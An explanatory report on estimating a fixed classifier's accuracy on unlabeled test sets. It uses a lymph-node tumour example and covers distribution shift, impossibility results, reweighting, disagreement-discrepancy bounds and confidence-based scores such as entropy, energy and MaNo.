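# Estimating a fixed classifier's accuracy on many unlabeled test sets

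## One fixed classifier and many test sets without labels

Dataset-centric evaluation is the problem of estimating one trained classifier's accuracy on each of several unlabeled datasets. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed list of classes. A label is the correct class of an input, usually supplied by a person, and accuracy is the share of inputs on which the classifier and the label agree. Without labels, these agreements can't be counted, so accuracy has to be inferred from the inputs and the classifier's outputs.

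Medical imaging is a typical setting. Suppose a research group has trained a classifier to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, and five hospitals want to use it. Each hospital has plenty of images but no pathologist free to label them. The group will not retrain the classifier for each site. Each hospital wants the group to estimate the classifier's accuracy on that hospital's images.

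Researchers can use the Camelyon17 dataset to measure how much a tumour classifier's accuracy drops at a new hospital. It contains 455,954 small patches from lymph-node slides at five hospitals, each labeled for whether its centre contains tumour. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on patches from three of the hospitals. It classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those hospitals correctly, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. Assuming 96.6% accuracy at the new hospitals would have overstated it by 17.9 and 29.3 points. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that includes these data, standard models averaged 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. The 70.3% average had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs, so even a labeled test of one model is a rough guide to the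 accuracy of another trained the same way.

### The task

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, introduced the problem in this form and called it automatic model evaluation. Researchers had estimated accuracy without labels before, for instance from how often several classifiers agree; the oldest such work that Deng and Zheng cite dates from 2004. Their version needs only one classifier. Given a trained classifier $f$ and an unlabeled dataset $D$, they ask for a function $A$ that returns the accuracy of $f$ on $D$:

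$$A(f, D) = a, \qquad a \in [0,1].$$

In ordinary image classification, each sample is an image labeled with a class, but here each sample is a whole dataset labeled with the classifier's accuracy on it. Deng and Zheng could therefore treat the problem as regression over many datasets.

An estimator usually has slightly more to work with than $f$ and $D$. In *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this task, it also gets a labeled validation set from the training distribution. Labeled data from that distribution are called source data. In the hospital case, the group has the classifier, held-out labeled patches from the three training hospitals, and five sets of unlabeled patches.

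The task assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed and that the test sets contain the same classes as the source data. Because the parameters are fixed, the model has a definite but unknown accuracy at each hospital. The second condition is needed because, as Deng and Zheng explain, their estimator would still return an accuracy for a dataset with entirely different classes, and that accuracy would be wrong.

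The problem is also called unsupervised accuracy estimation, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists it under performance prediction, separate from performance testing, where labels are available. The problem also arises outside image classification. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses it for the error rates of radar detectors whose surroundings change.

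### Probabilities and confidence

Most estimators start from the numbers a classifier computes on its way to a decision. For each input a neural network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $k$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_j$, and that probability is its confidence. If a patch gets a logit of 2 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier predicts "tumour" with 88% confidence. The prediction matrix contains these probabilities for the whole test set, with one row per image and one column per class.

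The simplest way to use that table is to average the confidences. With $n$ test inputs and $q_i$ the confidence on input $i$, the average confidence is

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i .$$

This average would estimate accuracy directly if confidence matched the probability of being right, so that about 88 of a hundred patches classified with 88% confidence were correct. The softmax formula does not guarantee this match. Doubling both logits in the example, to 4 and 0, raises the confidence to 98% without changing the decision. A classifier can therefore make the same mistakes at very different levels of confidence.

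In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) write for hospitals that have a new scanner and no annotators. They describe raw softmax probabilities as typically overconfident, which makes accuracy estimates based on them too optimistic. But in *PRISM*, a benchmark of pathology models, Koyun (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of eight large pretrained image models and found these classifiers underconfident in 252 of 288 combinations of model, dataset and amount of labeled data. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, so a fixed rule of thumb cannot correct it.

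This report therefore distinguishes label-free scores from accuracy estimates. A label-free score is any number computed from a model and an unlabeled dataset that is expected to change with accuracy. An accuracy estimate is a prediction of accuracy itself, in percentage points. Average confidence is a label-free score, but it is a good accuracy estimate only for some models on some data. A score-to-accuracy map, usually a straight line, converts a score into an accuracy estimate. Papers on the subject switch between the two goals. Yu and colleagues accept either as a solution to the task and note that only a few methods estimate accuracy itself, while most compute a surrogate for it.

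### How a test set can differ from the source data

Any difference between the source distribution and the distribution behind a test set is a distribution shift. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its correct class. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y),$$

and the usual vocabulary, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets it out, depends on which factor changes.

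Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but the correct class for a given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. For the lymph-node classifier, the shift comes from a different scanner or a different batch of dye. Earlier work cited in *WILDS* points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals. Accuracy falls because more of the images are now of kinds that the classifier handles poorly.

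Label shift is a change in class frequencies, $P(Y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class does not change, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. It can change a classifier's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class does not change. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of tumour patches and 85% of normal ones has 90% accuracy when the classes are equally frequent, but 86% at a hospital where a tenth of the patches contain tumour. Pathology data can be far more imbalanced. Koyun considered splitting Camelyon17 by slide, but the share of tumour patches would have ranged from 0.1% to 83% between the parts, so he sampled equal numbers of tumour and normal patches at every hospital. The WILDS version also balances the classes. Balancing removes a shift that would occur in a working hospital.

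Concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$, the correct label for a given input. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of local news. The same articles may circulate everywhere, but which of them count as local depends on where the newspaper is. In a hospital, the definition of a tumour could be revised without any change in the images.

The same work adds that covariate and label shift are less distinct than the formulas suggest, since classifying a change as one or the other depends mostly on whether one takes the input to cause the label or the label to cause the input. Real test sets also mix the types of shift. Camelyon17 is unusual in that all five hospitals define the label the same way. Koyun contrasts it with transfers between unrelated pathology datasets, where the tissue, the site and the meaning of a positive finding all change together.

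Independently of this division, a shift can be synthetic or natural. Researchers make a synthetic shift by altering images with a program. ImageNet-C, the standard example, applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to the same labeled photographs. This gives 95 test sets that need no new labels, because every altered image keeps its original label. A natural shift comes from differences in how people collected real data, such as new hospitals, other camera positions, later years, or sketches in place of photographs. Deployed classifiers encounter natural shifts, and each new one needs new labels before anyone can check an accuracy estimate on it.

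Estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data does not require explaining why accuracy dropped. *WILDS* separates the loss due to shift from any loss that arises because the new data are harder, as when wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the crop grows densely. This distinction matters for building a more robust model, but a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier only needs to know how accurate it will be.

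### One model on many datasets, or many models on one

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve label-free scores and separates two problems that earlier papers often treated as one. Dataset-centric evaluation estimates the accuracy of a fixed model on several unlabeled test sets, as in the five-hospital case. Model-centric evaluation ranks several candidate models on a single unlabeled test set, as one hospital would do when choosing among many tumour classifiers.

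Estimating one classifier's accuracy on many test sets and ranking several classifiers on one test set rely on the same kind of score, but success at one does not imply success at the other. In the five-hospital case, a classifier that habitually overstates its confidence does so at every site, and if the overstatement is regular enough, one can estimate it and subtract it. Different classifiers may overstate their confidence by different amounts. A candidate whose logits are twice as large as its rival's would rank higher by average confidence even if it made just as many mistakes. Ranking does require less in one respect, since a hospital that only wants the best candidate doesn't need to know its accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) addresses both difficulties with a system that estimates the performance of newly released models on new unlabeled workloads, in image classification and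 in translating questions into database queries.

Several neighbouring problems use similar tools.

- Confidence calibration adjusts a model's probabilities so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time; it can serve as a step toward an accuracy estimate, but its own target is the individual probability, and Deng and colleagues note that the match often breaks down under shift.
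- Out-of-distribution detection flags single inputs that do not resemble the training data or belong to none of its classes, so that the classifier can abstain on them.
- Domain adaptation uses the unlabeled test data to change the model, whereas dataset-centric evaluation leaves it alone.
- Prediction of in-distribution generalization forecasts accuracy on new data from the *same* distribution, in some methods from the weights and training set alone, and so has nothing to say about a new hospital.
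- Conformal prediction, which Li and colleagues add to the list, replaces each single answer with a set of classes that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate under certain assumptions; it does not report how often the classifier's first choice is correct.

### Measuring how good the estimates are

Researchers test an estimator on labeled test sets. They hide the labels while the estimator runs, then compare its estimates with the true accuracies. This and later sections use an invented example in which the lymph-node classifier is deployed at hospitals A to E, and its average confidence is the only score computed.

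| Hospital | True accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| E | 50 | 75 | 25 |

If tumour and normal patches are equally common, the classifier is no more accurate than random guessing at hospital E, and its average confidence there is 75%.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy over the $m$ test sets:

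$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\hat{a}_j - a_j\right| .$$

Using the confidences as accuracy estimates gives an average gap of (5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25) / 5 = 15 points. Deng and Zheng also use the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. Here it is 16.6 points.

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, answers a different question: how closely do the points follow a straight line? One first fits the line that best predicts accuracy from the score, writes $\tilde{a}_j$ for the value on that line and $\bar{a}$ for the mean accuracy, and computes

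$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)^2}{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and an $R^2$ of 0 means that the line predicts no better than the mean. In the example, accuracy equals twice the confidence minus 100 at every hospital, so $R^2$ is 1. With a single score, $R^2$ is also the square of Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which ranges from −1 to 1 and also shows the direction of the relation.

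Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, ignores the values and looks only at their order. It ranks the test sets once by score and once by true accuracy. With $d_j$ the difference between the two ranks of test set $j$, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} .$$

The five hospitals are in the same order in both rankings, so every $d_j$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1. If C and D swapped confidences, each would be off by one rank and $\rho$ would fall to 0.9. $\rho$ can also be 1 when the relationship is not linear. For example, confidences of 99, 98, 96, 92 and 84 would still give a $\rho$ of 1, but an $R^2$ of only 0.87.

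Both correlations in the table are perfect, yet the estimates are wrong by 15 points on average. This is possible because $R^2$ and $\rho$ measure how well average confidence tracks accuracy across the test sets, while the MAE measures how far average confidence is from accuracy on each one. Another classifier with the same five confidences but true accuracies of 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 would have the same perfect correlations and an MAE of zero.

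The two classifiers differ in their score-to-accuracy maps, which the confidences alone do not reveal. If pathologists labeled the patches at A and B, the accuracies there would give two points that fix the line, and the line would correctly predict 70, 60 and 50 for C, D and E. Labeled datasets used to fit the map for unlabeled test sets are called calibration shifts. The method works here because the invented numbers put all five hospitals on one line, but real hospitals are not guaranteed to fall on one.

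## When unlabeled data can settle accuracy and when they cannot

The points for the five invented hospitals fell on one line, and labels from two hospitals were enough to find that line. Without labels from any new hospital, an estimator has to assume something about how the new data differ from the source data. A smaller invented example shows how much the estimate can depend on that assumption.

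Suppose tumour and normal patches are equally common in the source data and the classifier uses a single yes-or-no feature, $x$, such as whether the cell nuclei look enlarged. The feature is present ($x=1$) in 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal ones, and the classifier predicts "tumour" exactly when $x=1$. It is right on 90% of tumour patches and 70% of normal ones, so its source accuracy is 80%. At a new hospital, 84% of the patches have $x=1$, compared with 60% in the source data.

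Assume label shift, so that tumours are more common there but look the same. The share of tumour patches, $q$, must then satisfy

$$0.9\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.84,$$

which gives $q = 0.9$. The classifier's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 88\%$.

Under covariate shift, a patch with a given $x$ is as likely to be a tumour as in the source data, where 75% of the patches with $x=1$ are tumours and 87.5% of those with $x=0$ are normal. The accuracy is then $0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.875 = 77\%$.

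The unlabeled patches are identical in the two cases, so collecting a million more would not close the 11-point gap. Concept shift can widen the gap to the full range from 0% to 100%. If the new hospital defined "tumour" so that the correct label for every patch was the opposite of the classifier's answer, accuracy on the same images would be 0%.

Unlabeled data can still rule out some assumptions. If 95% of the patches had shown $x=1$, label shift would have required 108% of them to be tumours. But label shift is compatible with any share of $x=1$ patches between 30% and 90%, and covariate shift is compatible with every share.

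### The impossibility result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They give the estimator the classifier, the exact source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the exact distribution of test inputs $p_t(x)$, which is far more than any hospital has. This removes sampling error. The only unknown is $p_t(y \mid x)$, the distribution of test labels given the inputs, and an assumption about the shift limits what it can be. They assume nothing about the classifier, so the estimator has to work for any function from inputs to classes.

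Under these premises, the known distributions determine the accuracy if and only if they and the assumption leave exactly one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$. If only one is possible, any classifier's accuracy can be calculated from it and $p_t(x)$. If two versions remain possible and differ on some inputs that occur in the test data, a classifier's accuracy can depend on which version is true. In a problem with classes 0 and 1, for example, a classifier could predict 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first version than under the second, but everything the estimator can observe is the same, so the estimator cannot determine the accuracy.

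In general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the test data, which also requires $p_t(y \mid x)$. No single method can therefore be right under every kind of shift. In the example, a method that returns 88% is wrong if the shift was covariate shift, and one that returns 77% is wrong if it was label shift.

Two candidate shifts may imply the same accuracy for a particular classifier, so unlabeled data can settle its accuracy between them without determining the labels. Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with two classes whose inputs follow two bell curves, but a sign error in their derivation leads them to state wrongly that covariate and label shift imply different errors for every classifier. The two assumptions give the same error if the classes are equally common in the source data and the classifier splits the curves at the midpoint. In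 the hospital example, accuracy is likewise 80% under either assumption if $x=1$ in 80% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones. The theorem still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the answers differ.

The result descends from work on learning. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what must hold between two distributions before a learner with labeled data from one and unlabeled data from the other can succeed. One condition they studied is that some classifier in the class under consideration has a low error on both. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard bound in which this condition appears:

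$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{discrepancy} + \lambda .$$

The discrepancy compares the two sets of unlabeled inputs, so it can be estimated. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Stavropoulos credits the 2010 paper with showing that $\lambda$ is unavoidable in the worst case, and adds that estimating it generally requires test labels. Garg and colleagues found the same obstacle when the only task is to estimate a fixed classifier's accuracy.

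### Estimators that are valid under a named assumption

Once someone names the shift and the assumption is true, accuracy estimation becomes ordinary statistics. Under covariate shift the standard tool is importance weighting. It takes the classifier's errors on labeled source data and counts each one more or less heavily, depending on how common that kind of input is in the test data:

$$\text{test error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{source}}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right].$$

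The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In the example, patches with $x=1$ get a weight of $0.84/0.60 = 1.4$ and patches with $x=0$ get $0.16/0.40 = 0.4$. Normal patches mistaken for tumours make up 15% of the source data, and missed tumours make up 5%. The weighted error is $1.4 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 5 = 23\%$, which matches the 77% accuracy.

Besides covariate shift, the formula requires every kind of test input to occur in the source data, which is a serious obstacle with images. In practice the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is unknown, and one way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to tell test inputs from source inputs. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes a calibration method that does this with logistic regression. But if a new scanner leaves a visible signature on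 every patch, the second classifier separates the hospitals perfectly, every source patch gets a weight of zero, and the formula returns an error of zero for any tumour classifier. The amount of data needed is also a problem, at least for learning. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions linking the two distributions, the number of samples needed to learn a good classifier grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

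Mandoline, which Chen, Goel and colleagues published in 2021, compares groups of inputs instead of raw images. The user supplies slicing functions, which group inputs by features the user expects to have shifted, and the method weights each group by its share of the test set. Suppose the source patches are 80% pale and 20% dark, and the classifier is right on 95% of the pale ones and 70% of the dark ones, for 90% overall. At a hospital where 70% are dark, the reweighted accuracy is $0.3 \times 95 + 0.7 \times 70 = 77.5\%$. Overlap is now easy to achieve, since both hospitals have pale and dark patches. But the user has to be right that no other change affects the classifier's accuracy within a group.

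Garg and colleagues did not know what had shifted in their test sets, so they tested a reduced version of Mandoline whose only slice was the classifier's own confidence. With confidences calibrated on source data, its mean absolute error ranged from 2.3 points on Amazon reviews to 31.5 points on a set of object photographs. The worst results came from BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet in which the test images of a class can come from subgroups absent in training. On its four datasets, the error was 11 to 17 points when the subgroups were the same and 22 to 32 points when they were new. New subgroups break the overlap condition, although every other method in the comparison also did worse on them. The test is weak evidence about Mandoline with well-chosen slices, but it shows how reweighting performs when nobody knows what shifted.

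Label shift calls for a different correction, which rests on the classifier's error rates within each class. Those rates carry over from the source data, because the inputs within a class have not changed. Let $\text{tpr}$ be the share of tumour patches that the classifier calls tumour, $\text{fpr}$ the share of normal patches that it calls tumour, and $r$ the share of test patches that it calls tumour. Then

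$$q = \frac{r - \text{fpr}}{\text{tpr} - \text{fpr}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = q\,\text{tpr} + (1-q)(1-\text{fpr}).$$

With $r = 0.84$, this gives the 90% and 88% in the example. Moreo traces the formula for $q$ to a 2008 method called adjusted classify and count, and notes that machine-learning researchers rediscovered it in 2018 as black-box shift estimation. Garg and colleagues describe a likelihood method that works for any number of classes, as long as no class's distribution of inputs is a mixture of the others'.

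The correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. In the example the denominator is 0.6, so a one-point error in $r$ moves $q$ by 1.7 points. If the classifier called 55% of tumour patches and 45% of normal patches tumour, the same error would move $q$ by 10 points. The label shift assumption also rules out the shift that matters most in Camelyon17, where a different scanner or dye changes how tumour patches look.

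### Accuracy, class frequencies and calibration

The label-shift correction estimated the class frequencies as a step in estimating accuracy. Moreo proved a general link for two-class problems between confidence calibration, estimating class frequencies (known as quantification) and predicting accuracy. A perfect solution to any one of them on the test data yields perfect solutions to the other two.

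A method for estimating class frequencies can also estimate accuracy if we use it to estimate the share of true tumours separately among the patches that the classifier calls tumour and those it calls normal. Accuracy is the average of the share of tumours in the first group and the share of normal patches in the second, weighted by group size. In the example, assuming covariate shift gives estimates of 75% tumours among the predicted tumours and 87.5% normal patches among the predicted normals, so the estimated accuracy is again 77%. Assuming label shift gives 96.4% and 43.75%, so the estimated accuracy is 88%. The equivalence does not avoid the impossibility result, because solving any of the three problems perfectly requires knowing something about the test labels.

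Moreo also tested whether methods from one field work in another. To simulate covariate shift, he trained sentiment classifiers on one collection of film or business reviews and gradually replaced the test reviews with reviews from another collection. To simulate label shift, he drew test sets with 0% to 100% positives from ten tabular datasets. The baseline estimate was the classifier's accuracy on held-out source data.

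Under covariate shift the baseline was off by about 5 points on average. Average thresholded confidence, which counts test inputs above a confidence cut-off, and difference of confidences, which fits accuracy to the change in average confidence, each cut this to just under 4 points. LEAP, a method designed for label shift, did no better than the baseline. Under label shift, with logistic regression as the classifier, the baseline was off by about 11.6 points, average thresholded confidence by 7.3, and LEAP and difference of confidences by roughly 4.4 each. LEAP ranked first over all the label-shift experiments, but with a naive Bayes classifier on one dataset of yeast proteins it was off by 32.5 points, more than the baseline.

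Moreo concludes that no method wins on every problem and under every shift. The rankings of methods for estimating class frequencies nearly reversed from one shift to the other. Difference of confidences came closest to working well throughout, but it had an advantage under label shift. It learns from validation samples that imitate a shift, and Moreo generated those samples with the same procedure as the test sets, so the method was trained on the kind of shift it was tested on. Moreo calls for better ways of detecting the type of shift. Such detectors can help where the data contradict an assumption, as with the impossible 108%, but no detector could tell the two cases of the hospital example apart.

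### The reply that real cases are not arbitrary

The proof relies on a classifier built so that its accuracy differs between two possible labelings of the data. Nobody deploys such a classifier, and real labels are not chosen adversarially against the classifiers that people do deploy. An estimator could therefore be wrong in some theoretical cases yet reliable on every distribution shift a hospital encounters.

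On many benchmarks, average thresholded confidence estimated accuracy to within a few points without any labels from the shifted data. On the new subgroups of BREEDS, though, its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points. Real shifts are evidently regular enough for some estimators to work much of the time, but these estimators can still fail without warning.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that bounding error is impossible without assumptions, but object that the assumptions behind existing estimators are hidden. Anyone who trusts a method because it worked on past shifts assumes that some unstated condition will hold for the next one. Rosenfeld and Garg propose a condition that people can at least examine, and use it to compute an upper bound on error.

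Their method trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the original on source inputs and to contradict it as often as possible on test inputs. The disagreement discrepancy of classifiers $h$ and $h'$ is their rate of disagreement on the test data minus their rate on the source data:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If the true labels $y^*$ take the place of $h'$, disagreement is simply error, so $\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$ exactly. Without test labels the last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the discrepancy of the critic that they find. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it follows that

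$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where hats mark values measured on samples and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and test inputs. With 10,000 of each and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root adds 3.4 points. With only 68 test inputs, as in some BREEDS shifts, it adds at least 18.

In the hospital example, a critic can follow only four rules: copy the classifier, reverse it, always say "tumour" or always say "normal". The last rule gives the largest discrepancy. It disagrees with the classifier whenever $x=1$, which happens for 84% of test patches and 60% of source patches, a difference of 24 points. Ignoring sampling error, the test error is therefore at most $20 + 24 = 44\%$, and the accuracy is at least 56%. Both the 77% and the 88% are above this bound, so it holds under either assumption. The bound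 is weaker than a single estimate, and concept shift could still push accuracy below it.

For real networks, Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's internal features or of its logits. They argue that the true labels are never the worst case, because accuracy on shifted data would then be exactly zero, which nobody observes. Some linear critic must make the classifier look at least as bad as the true labels do, but the true labels themselves need not be linear in the features.

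They tested the bound on eleven image datasets, including Camelyon17. The table gives the MAE and the coverage, which is the share of shifts where the true error did not exceed the predicted error. They reported separate results for networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which train a network to make its representations of source and test inputs indistinguishable.

| Method | MAE, other training (points) | Coverage, other training (%) | MAE, domain-adversarial (points) | Coverage, domain-adversarial (%) |
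|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12 | 10.8 | 2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100 | 19.2 | 100 |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99 | 9.4 | 75 |
| Bound on logits without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76 | 6.4 | 42 |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would have a coverage of about 50%. The two confidence methods fall well below that, so they usually overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that these overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. The bound errs in the safe direction, but with the critic on the features, a typical limit was 28 points too pessimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to make the confidence methods equally cautious by shifting or scaling their estimates, learning the adjustment on the other datasets. The adjusted methods still missed the intended coverage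 and had a larger MAE than the bound.

The domain-adversarial columns show a failure that Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. Domain-adversarial training suppresses the differences that a critic needs, so no critic finds a large discrepancy even when the true error is high. The main advantage of an explicit assumption is that such failures can be predicted. But as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error.

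In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) found that the bound is needlessly pessimistic where source and test inputs overlap, because the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the classifier on the same kind of input. They train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart and use it to reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on test inputs that look like source inputs. Their bounds were tighter on several real datasets and remained reliable. The method also requires that, in the overlap, the classifier disagrees with the true labels no more often on test data than on source data. A change in the definition of a tumour would violate this assumption. They also derive a general version that allows the labels to change, but it again includes $\lambda$, which they cannot calculate without test labels. They therefore set $\lambda$ to zero by assuming one labeling rule for both datasets.

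Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, identified a more dangerous problem. Training cannot maximise disagreement directly, because counts of disagreements have no useful gradient, so researchers optimise a smooth stand-in. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two classes, the stand-in used by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. A critic that misses the largest discrepancy makes the bound tighter than it should be, and possibly false. Marchant and colleagues' replacement penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With two classes the stand-ins are equivalent, so the change does not help a tumour classifier. In their experiments with a small $\delta$,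 the bound failed more often than $\delta$ allows with either stand-in.

Stavropoulos's own contribution tightens the classical bound but keeps $\lambda$. He replaces the training error and the discrepancy with a single quantity, shift multiaccuracy error. To compute it, he takes the rate at which the classifier disagrees with each candidate rule on the test inputs, subtracts that rule's error on the training labels, and keeps the largest difference. In the hospital example this is 34 points, compared with 44 for the two terms it replaces. The bound then adds $\lambda$, which is 43 points under covariate shift and 32 under label shift. The hospital could compute the 34 from its unlabeled patches and the source labels, but it would need labels of its own to know whether to add 43 or 32.

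## Scores computed from the classifier's own predictions

Most researchers have looked for label-free scores rather than bounds like Rosenfeld and Garg's. Most of these scores start from the prediction matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ for input $i$ and $p_i$ is the row for input $i$. Until 2023, researchers mostly measured the matrix's confidence, which is how certain the individual rows are. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) added dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions as a whole spread over the classes.

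An example with four patches and two classes shows the difference. The left column gives the probability of tumour, and the right column gives the probability of normal tissue.

$$P_{\text{split}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{collapsed}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{uniform}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

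Suppose the top two patches are tumours and the bottom two are normal. Then the split predictions are all correct, the collapsed predictions are correct on two of the four patches, and the uniform predictions are no better than chance.

### Confidence

Average confidence is 1 for both the split and the collapsed predictions and 0.5 for the uniform ones, so it does not detect the collapse onto one class. It is still one of the most widely used estimators, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*.

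Average confidence uses only the largest probability in each row, while entropy uses all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j .$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when all $k$ classes are equally likely. With three classes, the rows (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The score is the average of $-H(p_i)$ over the test set, so a higher score means more certainty.

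Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, went back to the logits. With $z_{ij}$ the logit of class $j$ for input $i$, the energy of that input is

$$E_i = -T\log\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_{ij}/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a positive constant. At $T=1$, a patch with logits 2 and 0 has an energy of −2.13. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, but an energy of −12.13. Energy thus keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels out. Peng and colleagues added fog of increasing severity to the images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As accuracy fell, average energy rose, so the two move in opposite directions.

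Their preferred score, meta-distribution energy, applies a softmax over the $n$ inputs instead of over the classes:

$$\text{MDE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{E_i}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{E_l}} .$$

If every input has the same energy, this equals $\log n$. The score depends on how energy varies across the test set and on the set's size. Adding the same amount to every energy doesn't change it. On synthetic shifts, Peng and colleagues found rank correlations with accuracy above 0.98 for images and above 0.84 for text.

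Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, give a reason why logits should carry information about accuracy. The absolute value of a logit is proportional to the distance between the input and that class's decision boundary in the network's feature space, and misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to a boundary. But the exponential in softmax magnifies any error in the logits. Their score, MaNo, replaces the exponential with the start of its Taylor series when the model looks uncertain on the test set:

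$$v(z) = \begin{cases} 1+z+\tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } \Phi \le 5,\\ e^{z} & \text{if } \Phi > 5,\end{cases}\qquad \Phi = -\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\log P_{ij}.$$

For logits of 2 and 0, the quadratic gives values of 5 and 1, hence a confidence of 0.83 instead of 0.88. For logits of 4 and 0 it gives 0.93 instead of 0.98. Dividing each row of values by its sum produces a new matrix $Q$, and the score is

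$$\text{MaNo} = \Big(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Raising the probabilities to the fourth power gives the largest ones most of the weight. Xie and colleagues proved that the fourth power of the MaNo score falls linearly as a generalised form of average entropy rises, so MaNo is also a confidence score.

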